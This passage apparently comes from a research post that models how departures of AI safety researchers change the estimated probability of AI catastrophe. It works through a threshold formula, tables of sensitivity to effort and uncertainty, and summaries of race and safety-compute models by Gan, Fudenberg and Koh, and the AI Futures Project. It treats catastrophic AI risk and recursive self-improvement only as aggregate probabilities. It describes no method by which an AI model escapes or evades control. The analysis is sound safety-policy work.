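The next table replaces the invented values of sE with the uncertainties calculated for 2030: 0.21 from the trend alone and, with lab shocks included, 0.22 if OpenAI has 15 researchers or 0.31 if it has 200.

| Median requirement and effort | sR | Trend alone | Lab shocks, 15 at OpenAI | Lab shocks, 200 at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement is 2.7 times effort | 1.5 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.3% |
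| Requirement is 2.7 times effort | 0.3 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Effort is 1.6 times requirement | 1.5 | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| Effort is 1.6 times requirement | 0.3 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 12.3% |

Turnover substantially changes the risk only in the bottom row, raising it by almost half. The forecaster in that row believes the field is on course to do enough and claims to know the requirement to within a factor of about 1.6. Someone planning a well-understood engineering project might be in that position.

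Probably no one can be in that position about alignment. Some people think current strategies are enough, while others think only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done, which would put the total required at five to ten times the work so far. If we treat a tenfold gap between such views as a 90 percent range, sR is about 0.7, and the wider range for 2030 moves P by about one percentage point.

Surveys suggest an even larger disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' estimates ran from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent. This spread is only indirect evidence about sR, because people can disagree about capability dates as well as the difficulty of alignment. The language models' estimates were much closer together,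 but the models were trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the requirement is well known.

Effort also differs from headcount in two ways that affect the table. First, all the work done before dangerous AI arrives counts towards the threshold, and a shock in 2030 affects only the last year of it. For the same lab shocks, the uncertainty in total work from 2026 to 2030 is about 70 percent of the uncertainty in the 2030 headcount. Second, effort includes compute, which adds uncertainty. If compute matters as much as people do and could easily be three times higher or lower than expected, sE rises to about 0.57, mostly because of compute. Even then, P in the top row falls only to 73.3 percent.

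### Lower average effort

Changing the level of effort affects the risk much more than changing its range. An 8 percent fall in effort raises the pessimist's risk from 74.6 to 76.3 percent, about three times the effect of doubling sE. Growth of 19 percent a year instead of 21 would lower the 2030 headcount by about 8 percent. A 20 percent fall in effort raises the risk to 79.1 percent, and a 50 percent fall raises it to 86.8 percent.

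The same holds for people who think the risk is low. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent already allows for a serious effort. If the threshold model is fitted to that estimate, with sR still at 1.5, doubling sE raises the probability of catastrophe to 10.6 percent, and halving the effort Ord expected raises it to about 21 percent.

A forecaster with limited time to study turnover should spend most of it on whether departures lower the expected amount of safety research.

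### Safety staffing and the speed of capabilities

The formula so far assumes that the requirement and the effort vary independently, but they may not. A company in a close race might cut safety work just as its models improve faster, so it would do less research and have less time to do it.

To allow for this, measure both quantities per year. The yearly effort required is the total research needed divided by the years left, so it doubles if dangerous AI arrives in half the time. The formula becomes:

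P = Φ((mR − mE) / √(sR² + sE² − 2ρ·sR·sE))

The new term ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of R and E. It is negative if staffing tends to be low when capabilities advance quickly. With sE at 0.4, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the pessimist's risk from 74.0 to 71.8 percent and raises the optimist's from 26.0 to 28.2 percent. Both changes are about four times as large as the effect of doubling sE, but still modest, because the average includes slower, better-staffed futures as well as fast, understaffed ones.

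The estimated risk is higher for a forecaster who thinks AI progress has already sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports on METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) If that halves the time left, the pessimist's estimate of the risk rises from 74.6 to 86.8 percent. Losing a fifth of the researchers as well raises it to 89.7 percent. Most of the increase comes from the lost time, but that part disappears if AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities.

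There is little evidence for a negative correlation between safety staffing and development speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rivals that race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, cites the Superalignment resignations as a sign that labs trade safety for speed. The resignations are consistent with this, but one team at one company cannot show how staffing usually varies with speed. Anthropic's example also fits a negative correlation, but in the reassuring direction, because the company transferred staff into safety work while delaying its next training run.

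Economic theory gives some reason to expect that losing safety researchers would speed up the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. Slower safety progress makes racing more likely because a firm that waits for safety to catch up has to wait longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, reaches a similar result in a different way. When safety research is less productive than in its main case, a month of delay adds less safety, and the racing labs push their capability research up to the limit the model allows.

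The two models differ on how safety gains affect racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, safer development also reduces the downside of speed. If a rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Risk would fall to about 46 percent if capability research stayed at 50, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. A forecaster who expects a large transfer into safety work to cut risk should check whether the company is also slowing down.

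### The lab that builds the most dangerous system

A total for the whole field includes researchers who may have no influence on the system that causes the catastrophe. Outsiders can publish methods, but people inside the lab have to apply them to an unreleased model, test it and persuade managers to wait.

The next table assumes the leading lab has 40 alignment researchers, McAleese's figure for Anthropic, and loses 40 percent of them. It starts from the pessimist's 74.6 percent and assumes the ratio of requirement to effort is the same inside the lab as in the field.

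| Whose effort determines whether the system is safe | Fall in that effort | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field's | 2.6% | 75.1% |
| Half the lab's own, half outsiders' | 20% | 79.1% |
| The lab's own only | 40% | 84.1% |

The same departures raise the risk by anywhere from half a percentage point to nearly ten, depending on how well outside research can replace the lab's own. The actual increase is presumably somewhere in the middle, because a lab with a depleted team can still read the many results that other researchers share but may not have enough people to use them.

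The range is also far wider for one lab than for the field. Independent yearly shocks of 40 percent build up to about 90 percent over five years, compared with 8 percent for the field total in the narrow count. Putting 0.9 into the formula for sE gives a probability of catastrophe of 71.6 percent for the pessimist and 28.4 percent for the optimist, a change of about three points for each. The argument for taking turnover seriously is therefore stronger for a single lab than for the field.

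Nobody knows which lab will get there first. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the safety team's share of all staff at five large AI companies, with figures ranging from under 5 percent to under 1 percent. Suppose the actual shares were 5 and 1 percent, and the pessimist's 74.6 percent risk applied to the company with the highest share. A company of the same size with the lowest share would have a fifth of the safety effort and, if only its own effort counted, a 96 percent risk. The comparison is crude, but it shows that a large safety workforce across the field would offer little protection if the least careful company got there first.

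### Gan's model of safety compute

Other models follow safety work over time, so the date of a loss matters as well as its size. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how a regulator should pay for extra safety research at one frontier lab. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The danger in any month is:

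danger = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability, and speed is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later danger. At the full-speed safety share, a year of research adds about one unit of knowledge and cuts later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been.

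The regulator can take compute from customers until they have lost 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff. Using this compute for safety at a constant rate raises safety's share to 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. The best plan Gan found for using it early puts more than a third of all compute into safety at the start and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. Using it early works better because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less while models are weaker and compute is scarcer. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

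These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. That setting makes safety research fairly productive. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. In a test where the danger continues after takeoff, one of Gan's plans with a constant safety share leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

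Gan's lab never interrupts its safety work, since the regulator can see and enforce every share of compute. The equations still allow a rough estimate of what an interruption would cost. Half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, so a team that loses all its compute for three months misses half of three months' learning:

3 × 0.086 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13 units of knowledge

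Every later danger is then about 14 percent higher. If this happens in the first three months, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 79 percent. Three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the last three months, and by Gan's figures in an earlier paper, a month at the level of danger reached at the very end would carry a 70 percent risk. But if the change happens in those three months, the probability of catastrophe rises only to about 77 percent, because knowledge gained in the final weeks has little time to help.

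The model gives a reason to worry more about a lab breaking up its safety team before takeoff than near the end, provided the lost work is never made up. But the model has no term for people, so the calculated risk would not change if the whole safety team resigned and the chips kept running.

### Whether other models allow for interruptions

None of these models includes a safety team that can shrink without warning. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold always rises at the same speed. If it stopped for a while, the effect would depend on how the firms were behaving. Two firms advancing in step with the threshold could pause until it moved again, and would lose time but run no risk. If they were racing, and the threshold normally rose at half their speed, the gap between capability and safety would grow twice as fast while the threshold was stopped.

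Gan comes closest to modeling a loss of continuity in a set of tests where safety knowledge loses value as models get stronger. This resembles what happens when experienced people leave and their methods no longer fit the newest systems. But the loss is gradual and Gan fixes its pattern in advance, so the tests don't cover a sudden closure.

The AI Futures Project's modelling is mainly about capabilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. In its proposals for regulation, the group used a later version to estimate how reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would slow capabilities progress. The 75 and 40 percent in its worked example are the group's illustrative judgements, not results of the model, so a different count of researchers would not change them.

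The group's proposed legal minimum for safety compute would protect a team's chips, but it would not stop researchers from resigning. However, a company could meet the requirement by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would let some of the work continue after its own team left.
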